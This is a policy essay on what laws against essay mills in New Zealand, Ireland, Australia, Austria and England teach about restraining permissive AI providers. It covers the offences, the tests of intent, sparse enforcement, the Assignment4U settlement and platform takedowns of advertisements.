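# What bans on essay mills teach about restraining permissive AI providers

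## What are essay mills, and why compare them with AI providers?

Contract cheating happens when a student submits work that a third party did without permission, usually for payment. An essay mill is a business that sells made-to-order academic work to students. The term "contract cheating" dates from 2006, but *A legal approach to tackling contract cheating?* (Draper and Newton, 2017) traces the trade to the "term paper mills" that sold essays on university campuses in the 1970s. Since 2011 New Zealand, Ireland, Australia and England have made it an offence to provide or advertise such work. Their laws are largely supply-side bans, which punish or block the providers of a service but not its users.

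Governments now face a related problem with artificial intelligence. Some AI companies refuse requests they consider harmful, and others accept them. A government can act against the more permissive companies, but their customers may go elsewhere. Several countries have already tried acting against suppliers in the essay mill trade.

### How an essay mill works

A student goes to a website and describes the assignment, including its length and deadline, and often the referencing style and the grade wanted. Some companies pass the order to one of their own writers. On other sites, the student posts the job anonymously and freelance writers bid for it.

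The writer is often in Kenya, where many people write excellent English and graduate jobs are scarce. Customers may not know this. The BBC's *The Kenyans who are helping the world to cheat* found many sites with profile pictures of white people, and many of the pictures were fake. One writer, David, was in the final year of his own degree and had written around 360 essays in two years for British and American customers. He earned 250 shillings, about $2.28, a page. He had no account on an essay site and took work from someone more senior who did. Writers also buy and sell accounts with good reviews, for as much as $4,550, so a student who picks a writer for their reviews may get someone who bought the account.

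Middlemen can keep most of the fee. The BBC put the site's cut at up to half. A Kenyan writer told The World, an American radio programme, that when a student pays $40 a page, the writer might get $6. That is 15% of the fee, when even a 50% commission would leave the writer half, and subcontracting like David's probably explains some of the gap. Prices vary widely. *Accused* (Gorichanaz, 2023) cites research on students who advertised for help on Twitter and were willing to pay an average of $33.32 per 1,000 words. At about 275 words to the page, $40 a page is more than four times that rate. Thomas Lancaster of Imperial College London, who has studied the trade for well over a decade, told The World that it was worth more than $1 billion globally.

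The student gets an unpublished text, so software that looks for copied passages finds nothing. The supplier may also be out of reach of any local court. *Are Essay Mills committing fraud?* (Draper, Ibezim and Newton, 2017) points out that the student, the writer, the auction site and an agent who relays the order can each be in a different country. Some sellers have no public website. *On his first day at Sydney Uni, Aaron joined a group chat* (Powers, 2026) describes recruiters who steered first-year students into a WeChat group of more than 400 people, posed as classmates, then offered leaked exam papers at $200 to $300 each.

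Mills rarely admit to selling essays for submission. UK Essays, for example, called its product "a perfect model answer" on its website and told customers not to submit it directly. The example comes from *Essay Mills and the Case for Legislation*, a paper in which Britain's Quality Assurance Agency for universities (QAA) argued for a ban. Draper and his colleagues checked 31 essay sites in July 2016. All 31 said the work was for "research" only, but all 31 also guaranteed that it was free of plagiarism, and 20 let the buyer specify a grade. It is hard to see why anyone would need a plagiarism guarantee or a specified grade in a study aid. Some years later, researchers asked the same questions about 25 sites in a further analysis, also titled *Are essay mills committing fraud?*, and found the research-only statement on 24 and the guarantee on 21. They judged the advertising potentially misleading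 when compared with the small print on 17 sites, up from eight in the first survey.

*Essay mill disclaimers are a joke* (Newton and Draper, 2018) mocks these disclaimers by opening with a notice forbidding anyone to hand the article in. But a disclaimer puts the responsibility for misuse on the student, and a prosecutor who has to prove that the seller intended to help somebody cheat must overcome a written statement to the contrary.

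A student who hands in a bought essay can be blackmailed by the people who sold it. In December 2018, a student union officer at Coventry University said that sellers had extorted up to £5,000 from students there.

### How many students buy work

The figures that campaigners quote most come from a 2018 review by Philip Newton of Swansea University, which pooled 71 survey samples with 54,514 participants. As Gorichanaz reports, Newton found that an average of 3.52% of students admitted to contract cheating across samples since 1978, and 15.7% in samples from 2014 onwards. Newton scaled the later figure up to 31 million students worldwide, and the QAA used it to argue for legislation.

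Both numbers are based on students' self-reports, and most of the surveys were weak. Fifty of the 71 samples consisted of whoever chose to respond. The overall response rate was under 6% in the samples for which Newton could calculate one. For more than half of the samples, there was no indication that the researchers had promised anonymity. Students who could be expelled for buying an essay have good reason not to respond, so essay buying is probably more common than the surveys suggest.

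The apparent jump after 2014 is even less certain. The large early studies were mostly North American, while many of the recent ones, including several with high rates, came from elsewhere. Students in these samples also reported more cheating of other kinds over time. Some of the rise may therefore reflect where the studies were done, or a general increase in cheating or in students' willingness to admit it.

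An Australian team led by the psychologist Guy Curtis measured the under-reporting directly. It used the Bayesian truth serum, a method that Times Higher Education's *Self-confessed cheats ‘the tip of the iceberg’* explains. Students answer for themselves and guess how others will answer, and the scoring favours answers that turn out more common than the group predicted. In theory, a truthful answer gives each student the best chance of a high score, because people tend to overestimate how many others are like them. With that incentive, about two and a half times as many students admitted cheating. The team then combined the admissions with the students' guesses about one another. In an interview in Universitas' *Guy Curtis*, Curtis put the result at 8 to 10% of Australian students, compared with about 2% in earlier Australian surveys. The new figure is an estimate from a model, but it is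 the better guide to how many students cheat, at least in Australia.

### Why legislators went after the sellers

A legislature could punish the students who buy essays or the mills that sell them. The QAA saw "no public interest" in making criminals of thousands of students whom universities can already discipline, up to expulsion. The English ban likewise spares students. The UK government's *Essay mills to be banned under plans to reform post-16 education* proposed making it an offence to provide, arrange or advertise the service for financial gain. According to the law firm Withers' *Essay writing services to be made illegal in England*, ministers presented students partly as victims who needed protection from the mills' deceptive marketing.

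Draper and Newton had more practical reasons. They noticed that the UK's Fraud Act 2006 fits the student better than the mill. A student who hands in a bought essay arguably makes a false representation for gain, while the mill can point to its disclaimer. But a student who pastes in a few paragraphs from a website does much the same, and in some studies almost 40% of students have plagiarised this way. If prosecutors applied this logic consistently, they would have millions of suspects. Draper and Newton also worried that lecturers, who already hesitate to report cheating because it takes time and makes them unpopular, might report less if it meant calling the police.

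These are good reasons to target sellers instead of students, but doing so has drawbacks. Students are the only party nearly always within reach of the university and the local courts, and a supply-side ban spares them to pursue sellers who may be anywhere. It also leaves demand unchanged. Draper and Newton concede that bad time management and the wish for a better grade would survive any law against sellers. Some of the supply is also hardly commercial. They cite preliminary Australian findings that students outsource work to friends and family more often than to companies.

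Universities can also use secure assessment, which does not depend on catching anyone. This is an examination or task done under conditions that let staff verify that the work is the student's own.

### Where AI comes in

Chatbots have given students a cheaper alternative to essay mills. They can now produce a credible answer to almost any written assignment within seconds, according to *Grappling with 'homework scams,' US universities shun AI detectors* (Chopra, 2026). As early as 2023, experts in Times Higher Education's *Essay mills ‘under threat from rise of ChatGPT’* thought that chatbots might threaten the industry far more than legislation had.

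The relevant comparison here, though, is between the suppliers. Many AI companies sell a safety-restricted product, an AI service whose provider refuses, filters or monitors some uses. OpenAI's usage policy, for example, has prohibited "academic dishonesty". A permissive provider allows uses that its competitors refuse. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?*, a legal study of how contract cheating laws bear on language models, includes an October 2023 survey of apps that offered to write or disguise students' essays. Most of the apps appeared to add little to a large company's model. One promised a refund if a detector caught the text, and the survey found no clause against academic dishonesty in any of the apps' terms. So a company can prohibit a use in its terms while another firm sells that same use of the company's model.

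Some AI models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their trained parameters and run them on their own machine. When a student uses a model this way, no company sees the requests or can refuse them.

Homework is a mild case. Governments have also moved against nudification services, apps or sites that use AI to make fake nude images of real people, and they face the same problem there. Restricting one supplier may only send its customers to another. The displacement rate is the share of blocked or refused demand that moves to another supplier. If it is close to 100%, a restriction prevents very little, and the firm that obeys it loses some business. If it is low, most of the people turned away give up.

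How many give up depends partly on how hard the next supplier is to find and pay. Governments have some influence over this because sellers rely on intermediaries to reach customers, such as search engines, app stores, hosts, payment companies and internet providers. A regulator that cannot find a mill's owner can still ask a payment company to drop the mill's account. It can also use site blocking, in which internet providers stop their customers from reaching a named website.

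The analogy is closest for permissive AI services that run on remote servers and charge a fee. Like an essay mill, such a service has to keep reaching customers and collecting their money, and authorities can interrupt either step. A downloaded model works without further contact with anyone, so the lessons from essay mills apply only in part, mainly to the websites that distribute the files and the apps that make them easy to use.

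### Enforcement and results

Whether anybody enforced these laws is a separate question from whether the harmful activity fell. Enforcement is fairly easy to check because prosecutions, penalties and blocked sites leave a public record.

The second, whether a ban reduces cheating, is much harder to establish. Draper and Newton, who drafted a model offence and wanted it enacted, accepted that success should mean fewer cases of contract cheating, but admitted that nobody had a baseline to measure from. Counts of students caught are of little use because markers seldom spot a bought essay. Surveys may become less reliable after a ban, since students could be less willing to admit to something the law now treats as a crime, and a drop in admissions would then look like a drop in cheating. Draper and Newton suggested that successful prosecutions of large sellers could make up for the missing evidence.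 Politically that may be true, but a conviction doesn't show that cheating fell, because the seller's customers may have quickly found another mill.

Google announced a ban on essay mill advertisements in 2007, but Draper and Newton reported that a search for such services still turned up paid advertisements ten years later.

A law can also work without convictions, if sellers shut down or leave because they fear one. Supporters of the English ban hoped for a similar effect. They conceded in Wonkhe's *Criminalising essay mills will make a huge difference* that most mills were outside the UK and that the authorities would probably prosecute only a few of the rest. In Times Higher Education's *Judge contract cheating law ‘on culture change, not prosecutions’* (2022), Tom Yates of the QAA said the law was valuable because it would stop the advertising and take away the excuse that essay mills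 are legal. That hope is reasonable, and a lack of prosecutions does not refute it, but confirming it would require evidence that students behaved differently.

Even if the mills' sales collapsed, universities might still be marking work that students did not do. A student who once paid a writer in Nairobi may now ask a chatbot instead.

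## What do the essay mill laws forbid?

The essay mill laws of New Zealand, Ireland, Australia, Austria and England all make it an offence to do a student's assessed work for them. They differ over what a prosecutor must prove about the seller, whether unpaid help counts, and who is responsible for prosecuting.

| | New Zealand (2011) | Ireland (2019) | Australia (2020) | Austria (2021) | England (2022) |
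|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden act** | Completing, providing or arranging an assignment; supplying exam answers; sitting an exam | Much the same acts as in New Zealand | Providing, offering or arranging work that is, or could reasonably be regarded as, a substantial part of an assessment task | Producing or supplying a work for someone to use as their own seminar paper, exam or thesis | Completing all or part of an assignment, including by supplying material for it |
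| **Knowledge or intent** | Intent to give an unfair advantage | None for doing the work in the student's place; intent for providing or arranging an assignment | None as to the student's enrolment or the nature of the task | Seller knew, or could assume from the circumstances | None, but the seller can prove reasonable diligence as a defence |
| **Payment required?** | No | No | Yes for the crime, no for the civil penalty | No | Yes: the service must be commercial |
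| **Advertising** | Offence to advertise knowingly, or to publish an advert without reasonable excuse | Offence to advertise or publish an advert; some services require knowledge | Offence to advertise or publish an advert | Offence to offer the service publicly | Offence for the seller, with no diligence defence |
| **Maximum penalty** | NZ$10,000 | €100,000 and five years' prison | 500 penalty units and two years' prison; five times the fine for companies | €25,000, or €60,000 for those seeking regular income; four weeks' prison for repeat offenders | A fine with no set maximum |
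| **Foreign sellers** | No express rule | No express rule | Covered wherever they are | No express rule | Offence must take place in England or Wales |
| **Enforcement** | Police; the qualifications authority can seek injunctions | Quality and Qualifications Ireland can start prosecutions | Higher education regulator | District administrative authorities | Police and Crown Prosecution Service |

### What the seller has to know

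The American laws are the oldest, with California passing one in 1976. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* counts 17 states with some provision on contract cheating. California prohibits preparing or selling written material for compensation if the seller knew, or reasonably should have known, that someone would submit it for academic credit. Its courts can grant whatever relief they find adequate. Florida applies a similar test to people who advertise the service, and its maximum penalty is 60 days in jail or a $500 fine.

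Maryland's law covers far more conduct. It applies to the sale of any assistance in the "preparation, research, or writing" of an academic paper, but only if the seller knows that the buyer intends to submit the paper substantially unchanged. Oregon and Massachusetts also combine a broad description of the forbidden help with a knowledge requirement. That requirement protects honest tutors, but also any mill that can plausibly say it thought the customer wanted a study aid. In most states only ordinary prosecutors can bring a case, though Illinois lets universities refer cases to them.

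New Zealand set the most demanding test for an offence. Under its *Education Amendment Act 2011*, a person who provided an assignment committed an offence only if they did so "with the intention of giving a student an unfair advantage". Parliament kept this wording, and the NZ$10,000 maximum fine, in the *Education and Training Act 2020*. However, the 2020 Act makes a company's intention easier to prove, because it is enough to show that an employee or agent acting within their authority had the intention. In 2011 that rule applied only to false claims about qualifications and courses.

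Draper and Newton warned that a large company might treat the fine as a running cost. They reported that one New Zealand company, Assignments4U, had received more than NZ$1.1 million over five years. The maximum fine for an offence would be less than 1% of that.

Ireland modelled its law on New Zealand's but dropped the intent requirement from part of it. Under the *Qualifications and Quality Assurance (Education and Training) (Amendment) Act 2019*, undertaking an assignment "in the enrolled learner's stead" is an offence whatever the person intended. Providing an assignment, or arranging for someone else to provide it, is an offence only if the person intends to give the student an unfair advantage.

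It isn't obvious which of these an essay mill does. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* reads the rule without intent as aimed at people who take students' places in examinations. But a separate paragraph covers sitting an exam for a student, and the paragraph about assignments seems to fit a ghostwriter quite well. The company that takes the order and passes it on looks more like someone "arranging the provision" of an assignment. If so, a prosecutor would have to prove intent to convict the company, but not to convict the writer, who may be in Kenya. Under the *Qualifications and Quality Assurance (Education and Training) Act 2012*, the maximum prison term is five years, and fines can reach €100,000 in the more serious cases.

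Austria's test falls between requiring intent and not requiring it. Under § 116a of its Universities Act, as published by JUSLINE, ghostwriters are liable if they know, or can assume from the circumstances, that a student will use the work to prove an independent achievement that the student did not make. Unpaid ghostwriters are liable too, unless their help leaves the student's intellectual independence intact. Offenders forfeit the fee, or pay its value if they no longer have it. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* describes the offence as excluding private universities and universities of applied sciences, but a provision reproduced in the Austrian Parliament's *Textgegenüberstellung*, a side-by-side comparison of current and proposed law, applies it to a broader class of institutions. The paper's description may therefore be wrong or out of date.

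### The case for strict liability

In January 2017 the House of Lords debated an amendment by Lord Storey that would have created a UK offence with wording very similar to New Zealand's. Baroness Goldie objected that it might be hard to prove a provider intended to give an unfair advantage. She also objected that "unfair advantage" was vague, since a student who can afford a private tutor arguably has one over a student who can't. The amendment failed.

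Draper and Newton's 2017 proposal is largely an answer to both objections. They argued that intent is hard to prove because the mills' disclaimers attribute any plan to cheat to the student. A prosecutor can point to the plagiarism guarantee and the choice of grades, but must persuade a court beyond reasonable doubt that these reveal the company's real purpose. Proving a company's intent is also difficult in Britain because case law generally looks for the intention of the directors and perhaps a few other senior officers, who may never see an order.

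Their solution was strict liability, which means that a prosecutor has to prove what the defendant did but not what the defendant intended. They gave the example of driving without insurance, which is an offence even if the driver forgot to renew the policy. Under their draft, anyone who supplied an assignment would be guilty unless they could prove that they did not know, and could not with reasonable diligence have found out, that the student might submit it.

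They considered a milder alternative from some older American laws, based on what the seller ought to have known. They rejected it because prosecutors would still have to prove this beyond reasonable doubt.

Reversing the burden of proof seems reasonable for an essay mill. The company knows what it asked its customers and what checks it made, while a prosecutor would have to reconstruct them. A company that asked for the deadline, the referencing style and the desired grade would also struggle to show that it did not know what the essay was for.

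To answer the objection about vagueness, Draper and Newton replaced "unfair advantage" with a test borrowed from plagiarism, based on whose work it is. Under their draft law, providing only part of an assignment is an offence only if nobody could reasonably consider the result to be the student's own.

### How the English offence works

England adopted much of this in the *Skills and Post-16 Education Act 2022*, whose provisions on cheating services took effect on 28 June 2022. Suppose a company sells a student in Leeds an essay on a title set by her lecturer, and a freelancer writes it. A prosecutor would apply the definitions in section 26 roughly as follows.

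1. The customer must be a student. The Act covers people on relevant courses at English universities, colleges and sixth forms, and others over compulsory school age who have entered for a regulated qualification at a place in England.
2. The course must require the student to complete the assignment personally. "Personally" includes any assistance that the course permits, so if her university allows proofreading, a proofreader who keeps within its rules commits no offence.
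3. The seller must complete all or part of the assignment. This includes giving the student material that she could use in it, provided that someone prepared the material in connection with the assignment or that it has not been "published generally". Free websites and ordinary textbooks count as published. A menu of ready-made essays for sale does not, according to the bill's explanatory notes.
4. The result must be something that could not reasonably be considered the student's own work. This is Draper and Newton's test, almost word for word.
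5. The seller must act in the course of business. The freelance writer is also covered if a business arranged the job, but a flatmate who writes the essay as a favour is not.

The third step deals with the claim that a mill sells only "model answers". The prosecutor has to show only that the student could have used the essay, not that she did. If she asked for a service that amounts to completing her assignment, anything the mill sends in response counts as connected with the assignment.

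Section 27 makes it an offence to provide such a service or to arrange for someone else to provide it. The seller has a defence if it can prove that it did not know, and "could not with reasonable diligence have known", one of three things: that the student would or might use the material in the assignment, that the student had to complete the assignment personally, or that the help was not permitted.

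If the company's standard terms contain a promise that the student will not use the essay, a court cannot treat that promise "of itself" as sufficient evidence for this defence. The words "of itself" still allow a company to offer its terms as supporting evidence if, for example, it had also asked to see the university's rules. But the new rule removes most of the protection that mills were getting from such terms.

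Under the same section of the Act, a student who merely uses an illegal essay service does not commit either the offence of encouraging a crime or that of assisting one. Without this protection, the student might be guilty, as a person who orders an illegal service ordinarily might be.

Advertising is a separate offence under section 28, and it is simpler to prove because there is no diligence defence and nobody has to have bought an essay. But it applies only to a person who arranges an advertisement in which they offer the service or are presented as available to provide it. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* suggests that the offence would extend to Google and Meta if they refused to remove an illegal advertisement after notice. That looks doubtful on the wording of section 28, at least for the main offence, because neither company is offering to write the essay. New Zealand, Ireland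 and Australia have offences that expressly cover people who publish the advertisements, and Draper and Newton's draft had one too.

England left out two other parts of their proposal. Their offence would have applied to friends and family, although they wanted prosecutors to concentrate on large companies. They also suggested borrowing from the Bribery Act 2010, which applies to foreign companies that do any part of their business in the UK. Under that approach, the company, the writer and the advertiser could all be prosecuted over an essay submitted to a British university, even if none of them was in Britain. They admitted that enforcing such a law abroad could be difficult. England's offences cover only acts in England or Wales, so a mill that operates entirely from overseas can probably ignore them.

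### The cost of broad offences

A requirement to prove intent distinguishes essay mills from tutors, editors and students who lend friends their notes. If legislators remove that requirement, the law has to distinguish them by how it describes the forbidden act, and it is hard to write a description that covers only the mills.

IPEd's *Deterring academic cheating services*, written for professional editors, describes concerns that Australia's 2019 draft bill could catch legitimate support such as editing. CAPA (2019), which represents Australian postgraduates, supported a law against commercial providers but asked for a narrower offence. The government responded with examples in its explanatory memorandum. In one, Claire is paid to correct the grammar and formatting of Debbie's doctoral thesis, which Debbie's university allows. Claire commits no offence because her editing is not a substantial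 part of the task. In other examples, students who sell their study notes or provide old assignments also commit no offence.

These examples suggest that editors may correct grammar, but they do not settle whether an editor may reorganise an argument or rewrite a weak chapter. That depends on what counts as "substantial", and perhaps on the university's rules.

The *Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency Amendment (Prohibiting Academic Cheating Services) Act 2020* also applies to people who charge nothing. The criminal offence requires a commercial purpose, but the civil penalty does not, so a father who writes his daughter's essay is in principle liable for up to 500 penalty units. A penalty unit, which rises with inflation, was A$313 in July 2023, and at that rate the father's maximum would be A$156,500. The Australian Greens moved an amendment to confine the civil penalty to commercial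 services, but the Act as passed has no such limit. England's commercial requirement is better in this respect because it exempts families, and universities can still discipline the student.

The laws also burden honest sellers, even if nobody prosecutes them. An English tutor who writes a sample paragraph for a client's coursework may have a good defence, but she would have to prove it, and she has no court decisions to rely on when judging what is legal. *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* argues that with so few prosecutions the courts are unlikely to clarify the law, which leaves online platforms to decide what is illegal when they enforce their own terms. It also argues that the English and Australian offences are broad enough to apply to general-purpose chatbots, which nobody designed to help students cheat.

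### Who can bring a case

Removing the intent requirement helps only if somebody looks for offenders. England's Act names no enforcing body, so investigations fall to the police and prosecutions to the Crown Prosecution Service, both of which have more serious crimes to deal with. The QAA, which had campaigned for the ban, announced in July 2022 that it would give up its role as England's designated quality body. The Office for Students, the university regulator, took over that role, but the Act gives it no power to investigate mills.

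For England's main offence, the prosecutor also has to show that the company provided a service "for a student in relation to a relevant assignment". The obvious witness is the student, who would be admitting to her university that she used the service. Only magistrates' courts can try the offence, and under the general rule in the Magistrates' Courts Act 1980 a prosecutor has six months from the offence to begin such a case, whereas Austria allows 30 years. If an English university discovers a bought essay at the end of the year, it may already be too late to prosecute.

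Australia avoided most of these difficulties. Its Act makes the higher education regulator, the Tertiary Education Quality and Standards Agency (TEQSA), responsible for enforcement. The government had already provided A$1.1 million in the 2018–19 budget for action against cheating, followed by A$660,000 a year. These are modest sums, but *AI providers as criminal essay mills?* found no other jurisdiction with a dedicated budget.

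TEQSA also has an easier case to prove. It generally does not have to show that a seller provided work to a particular student, so a website that offers essays to Australian students can be enough evidence. In a criminal case, strict liability applies to the student's enrolment and to the fact that the work was an assessment task. If TEQSA seeks a civil penalty instead, it only has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, a lower standard than the criminal one. For a company, a court can multiply the maximum civil penalty by five, to A$782,500 at the 2023 rate. The law applies to sellers "in Australia or elsewhere", according to TEQSA's *Prohibiting commercial academic cheating services bill fact sheet* (2022).

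To investigate, TEQSA can demand information and documents from anyone it reasonably believes can provide them, with exceptions for the suspect's lawyers and for national security. It can also pass the names of suspected customers to their universities, so an investigation of a mill can get students into trouble even though the Act creates no offence for them.

The other countries' authorities have fewer options. The New Zealand Qualifications Authority can ask the High Court for an injunction against a seller but cannot prosecute. Quality and Qualifications Ireland can start a prosecution but has no special power to block a website. In Austria the basic offence is administrative, so a district authority can impose the fine without a criminal trial, but it must still identify the ghostwriter.

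Australia's site-blocking power works even when nobody can identify the seller. TEQSA can ask the Federal Court to order internet providers to block a cheating site and search engines to stop listing it. The Act requires TEQSA to notify the site's operator, but the court can waive this if TEQSA has made reasonable efforts to find the operator and failed. The order can also cover new addresses for the same site once TEQSA and the internet provider agree in writing that the site has moved, so TEQSA would not have to return to court each time a mill changed its domain name.

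## How often have the laws been enforced outside Australia?

Outside Australia, the essay mill laws have led to almost no court cases. By December 2025 no English case had reached a first hearing, and New Zealand's one large investigation ended in a civil settlement without criminal charges. No prosecution is known in Ireland or Austria, though that is weaker evidence than an official statement that there were none. In the United States, the best-known actions against term-paper companies are civil and decades old.

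### England

The English figure comes from what prosecutors and the Department for Education told the BBC for an investigation published in December 2025. As far as either body knew, no offence under the 2022 Act had reached a first court hearing in the law's first three and a half years. Police inquiries that ended without a charge would not be counted, and the figure does not cover 2026. The BBC also found dozens of firms still advertising.

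Ministers had reason to expect few prosecutions. In May 2019, three years before the ban, a member of the House of Lords asked how many essay mills the authorities had prosecuted or closed. Viscount Younger of Leckie replied for the government that running one was not yet an offence, and that countries that had outlawed essay mills "appear to have had limited success" in prosecuting them (Parallel Parliament, *Students*, 2019).

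After the Act became law in April 2022, Alex Burghart, the skills minister, wrote to internet companies to tell them about the ban and ask for help keeping essay mills from advertising online, according to the education department's blog post *Essay mills are now illegal* (Education Hub, 2022). He could do little more than ask, because the advertising offence probably does not cover platforms. The UK's advertising regulator, the ASA, explained the offence to marketers in *Running down those mills*, but mills based overseas have little reason to heed it.

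### New Zealand and the Ateama case

New Zealand has come closest to a prosecution. Ateama Ltd was one of three companies behind Assignment4U (sometimes written Assignments4U), a ghostwriting business linked to Steven Quan Li and his wife Fan Yang. The business was about as easy a target as an essay mill can be, because the couple lived in Auckland and students could walk into its office on Cook Street (RNZ, 2018).

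According to the police, a student supplied the question, the word limit, the relevant textbooks and sometimes a university login. The company generally charged by the word, charged more for a better grade or faster turnaround, and gave store credit if the essay fell short of the grade ordered. Li and Yang said they sold model answers and told students not to submit them, a disclaimer the police called "a sham". They said the company also checked spelling and helped students sell second-hand textbooks.

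In 2013, an exposé in the *Sunday Star-Times* led police and the New Zealand Qualifications Authority (NZQA) to open an inquiry into the essay mill Ateama, and NZQA asked the High Court for an injunction to stop it operating. Ateama's website closed, and police searched its offices and seized computers. The NZ Herald reported that students might have submitted as many as 10,000 assignments from Ateama.

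In 2014 the police sought to freeze the couple's property. The NZ Herald reported that bank records for the three companies showed deposits with references such as "essay fee" and repeated payments to individuals that looked like writers' earnings. The receipts of more than NZ$1.1 million that Draper and Newton reported came from 538 payments over seven years, not five. Justice Sarah Katz found reasonable grounds to believe that the couple had benefited from significant criminal activity and froze eight properties. Their lawyer told the court that the evidence could raise only suspicion, according to the NZ Herald.

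The case took another four years to reach a full hearing. It was a civil claim under the Criminal Proceeds (Recovery) Act, which allows police to recover the profits of crime without a conviction and on the lower civil standard of proof. The court set aside four weeks in June 2018, but the parties settled within days. RNZ's *Alleged cheating services for students to pay $2m in settlement* (2018) put the total at NZ$2.12 million, while New Zealand Police's *Police pleased with settlements in case against Auckland cheating service* (2018) gave NZ$2.2 million. Nobody admitted liability, and the police never laid criminal charges.

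The police had asked for about NZ$4.69 million, which is 11,549 assignments multiplied by an average price of NZ$406. According to *More than $2.2m forfeited to police by 'ghostwriter' uni service* (Savage, 2018), Justice Mark Woolford thought the gap between this claim and the amount forfeited was less significant than it looked, for two reasons. About 70% of the price had gone to the writers, and the company had sold only 3,200 of the assignments after August 2011, when the offence the police relied on took effect.

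On those figures, sales after August 2011 brought in about NZ$1.3 million, and the company had around NZ$390,000 left after paying the writers. The family gave up more than five times what was left. But the settlement also covered allegations that relatives had misled banks to get mortgages, and the judge would not release details of who was paying what, so it is impossible to say how much of the money was for essays.

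The sum was still more than 200 times the maximum fine for selling an assignment. The proceeds-of-crime law was the better tool for punishing a profitable mill, but it worked because the family had property in New Zealand that a court could freeze. A mill with no assets there would have much less to lose.

The settlement also left the cheating offence untested in court. Justice Woolford noted that no New Zealand court had ruled on the company's business model, so it remains unclear whether a disclaimer like Assignment4U's would defeat a charge that requires proof of intent. The police said the case showed their commitment to confiscating profits "even when there might be insufficient evidence to commence a criminal prosecution". Five years of work, the seized hard drives and the bank records had apparently not given them enough evidence to prosecute.

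Later New Zealand cases are hard to find. Spicer (2020), in *Illegal essay-writing services*, quotes Myra Williamson, a law lecturer at the University of Waikato, who called Assignment4U "the closest we have ever come to prosecution". Her statement covers the period up to March 2020. No prosecution since then has come to light, but no authority has published a count. The trade continued. Spicer, writing for the consumer organisation Consumer NZ, posed as a student and bought a first-year essay for $85. It had poor grammar and badly referenced sources.

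In 2021 the Australian regulator, TEQSA, gave NZQA a list of 2,064 websites that it suspected of selling essays. NZQA told the education minister in its *Aide-Memoire* (2021) that it would offer the list to universities and colleges to use "as they see fit". Its lawyers had advised it to obtain confidentiality undertakings first, partly in case one of the websites sued for defamation. This concern suggests that NZQA was not close to taking an essay mill to court.

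NZQA also knew about Assignment Joy, a service based in eastern China. A ghostwriter who allegedly worked for it claimed to have written more than 500 papers for students in New Zealand over ten years, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Minister confident unis combating cheating despite whistleblower claims*. NZQA responded that institutions had the primary responsibility for academic integrity. One of them, the polytechnic Wintec, had caught a student using Assignment Joy and given the work zero marks. That student is the only person known to have been penalised in the case. Meanwhile, universities were asking the government for a law to block 40 cheating sites nationally.

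### Ireland

Ireland, unlike England, has a designated prosecutor in Quality and Qualifications Ireland (QQI), the state agency for education standards. QQI's *Prosecution of contract cheating* lists the offences and penalties but no convictions.

In February 2024, more than four years after Ireland introduced the offences, QQI (2024) was still consulting the public on how it intended to implement them. QQI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes the agency's regulatory activity as monitoring social media and advertising sites and asking them to remove illegal content. It does not mention any prosecutions, and QQI would very likely have publicised a first conviction. We found no Irish prosecutions, but QQI has not explicitly said that it has never brought one.

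### Austria and the United States

Austria's record is the hardest to interpret. No fine for ghostwriting under the 2021 rules is publicly known, but authorities can impose one without a trial, so outsiders would normally hear of it only if the ghostwriter appealed to a court. It is also unclear what happened to the ghostwriting agencies after 2021. Under the 30-year time limit, a thesis ghostwritten in 2022 could still lead to a fine around 2050.

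The best-known cases in the United States were civil. In *State v. Saksniit* (1972), New York's attorney general obtained an injunction against a term-paper business. In 1997, Boston University sued companies that sold papers online, mainly under federal racketeering law, but a federal judge dismissed the racketeering claims the following year. No later criminal case against an essay mill is known, though with laws in 17 states and hundreds of local prosecutors, a small case could easily go unnoticed.

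### Why there are so few cases

The most obvious obstacle to enforcement is that many sellers are abroad. The Irish Times reported that QQI can take legal action only against services based in Ireland. One company that advertised to Irish students in 2021 gave a UK phone number. The English ban has a similar limit.

It can also be hard to tell who the seller is. Spicer's ghostwriter claimed an education degree and a five-star rating, but his profile photo belonged to a dental graduate in Boston who had never heard of him. A 2018 study mentioned in her article found that many supposedly separate sites shared PayPal details, phone numbers or internet addresses. A few operators may therefore run many brands, which would make the industry look bigger than it is. Shared payment details also give an investigator somewhere to start, since a payment company presumably knows who owns the account it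 pays.

Evidence is also hard to get. Students who testify may have to admit to cheating, and the Wintec case shows them what to expect if they do. Lecturers often don't report their suspicions either, so many cases never reach an investigator. In a large Australian survey that Spicer describes, around two-thirds of the academics who responded had suspected that a student had not written a piece of work, but only about half of those had reported it.

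Time limits also make prosecution harder. According to its *Prosecution policy*, NZQA faces a 12-month limit for most of the education offences it prosecutes, counted from the date of the offence rather than its detection. England's limit is shorter, at six months. NZQA also needs credible evidence against an identifiable individual and has to weigh each case against its available resources.

None of this fully explains the Assignment4U case, since the company was local, had known owners and left bank records. New Zealand's requirement to prove intent was probably the deciding factor. Without that requirement, an English mill with an office and a British director should be easier to convict than Li and Yang were. But England left it to the police to decide whether to investigate, and they are unlikely to make essays a priority. Even in New Zealand, the police acknowledged that the journalists'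 work had led directly to their investigation.

Ireland's experience suggests that naming a specialist agency is not enough to get the law enforced either. QQI's main regulatory work is assessing colleges and their courses. It has apparently found it easier to ask platforms for help than to take anyone to court, which is a sensible choice for a small agency.

### Can the law work without prosecutions?

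In April 2022, while the bill to ban essay mills in England was awaiting royal assent, the QAA's Tom Yates told Times Higher Education not to expect a slew of convictions. He argued that the law would reduce advertising and remove the "it's not illegal" excuse. Because he said this before the law took effect, it is fairer to treat his argument as a prediction than as an excuse for the lack of prosecutions. His claim about advertising can be tested against what platforms have done since then.

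The best evidence in its favour comes from Ireland. Between October 2024 and September 2025, QQI reported 81 items on TikTok and 84 on YouTube, and the platforms removed all of them. QQI had also found no illegal advertisements on the classified-ad sites DoneDeal, Adverts and Gumtree for almost a year. The Irish law clearly helped, because a regulator that can call an advertisement illegal can make a stronger request than one that merely finds it distasteful, and the platforms seem willing to comply.

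The 100% removal rate, however, covers only the items that QQI reported. Nobody knows how many QQI missed, how many students saw an advertisement before it came down, or how quickly the sellers put up another. In total the platforms removed 165 items, or about three a week for the whole country. QQI also says it has "routinely" found infringements on TikTok and YouTube, so the removals evidently do not stop sellers from posting.

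Sellers can easily replace advertisements that are taken down. When Spicer found three essay-writing listings on Trade Me, a New Zealand auction site, the company removed them. Four days later the same trader had put up almost identical ones. Trade Me then banned the trader, but somebody outside the company had to notice the listings both times.

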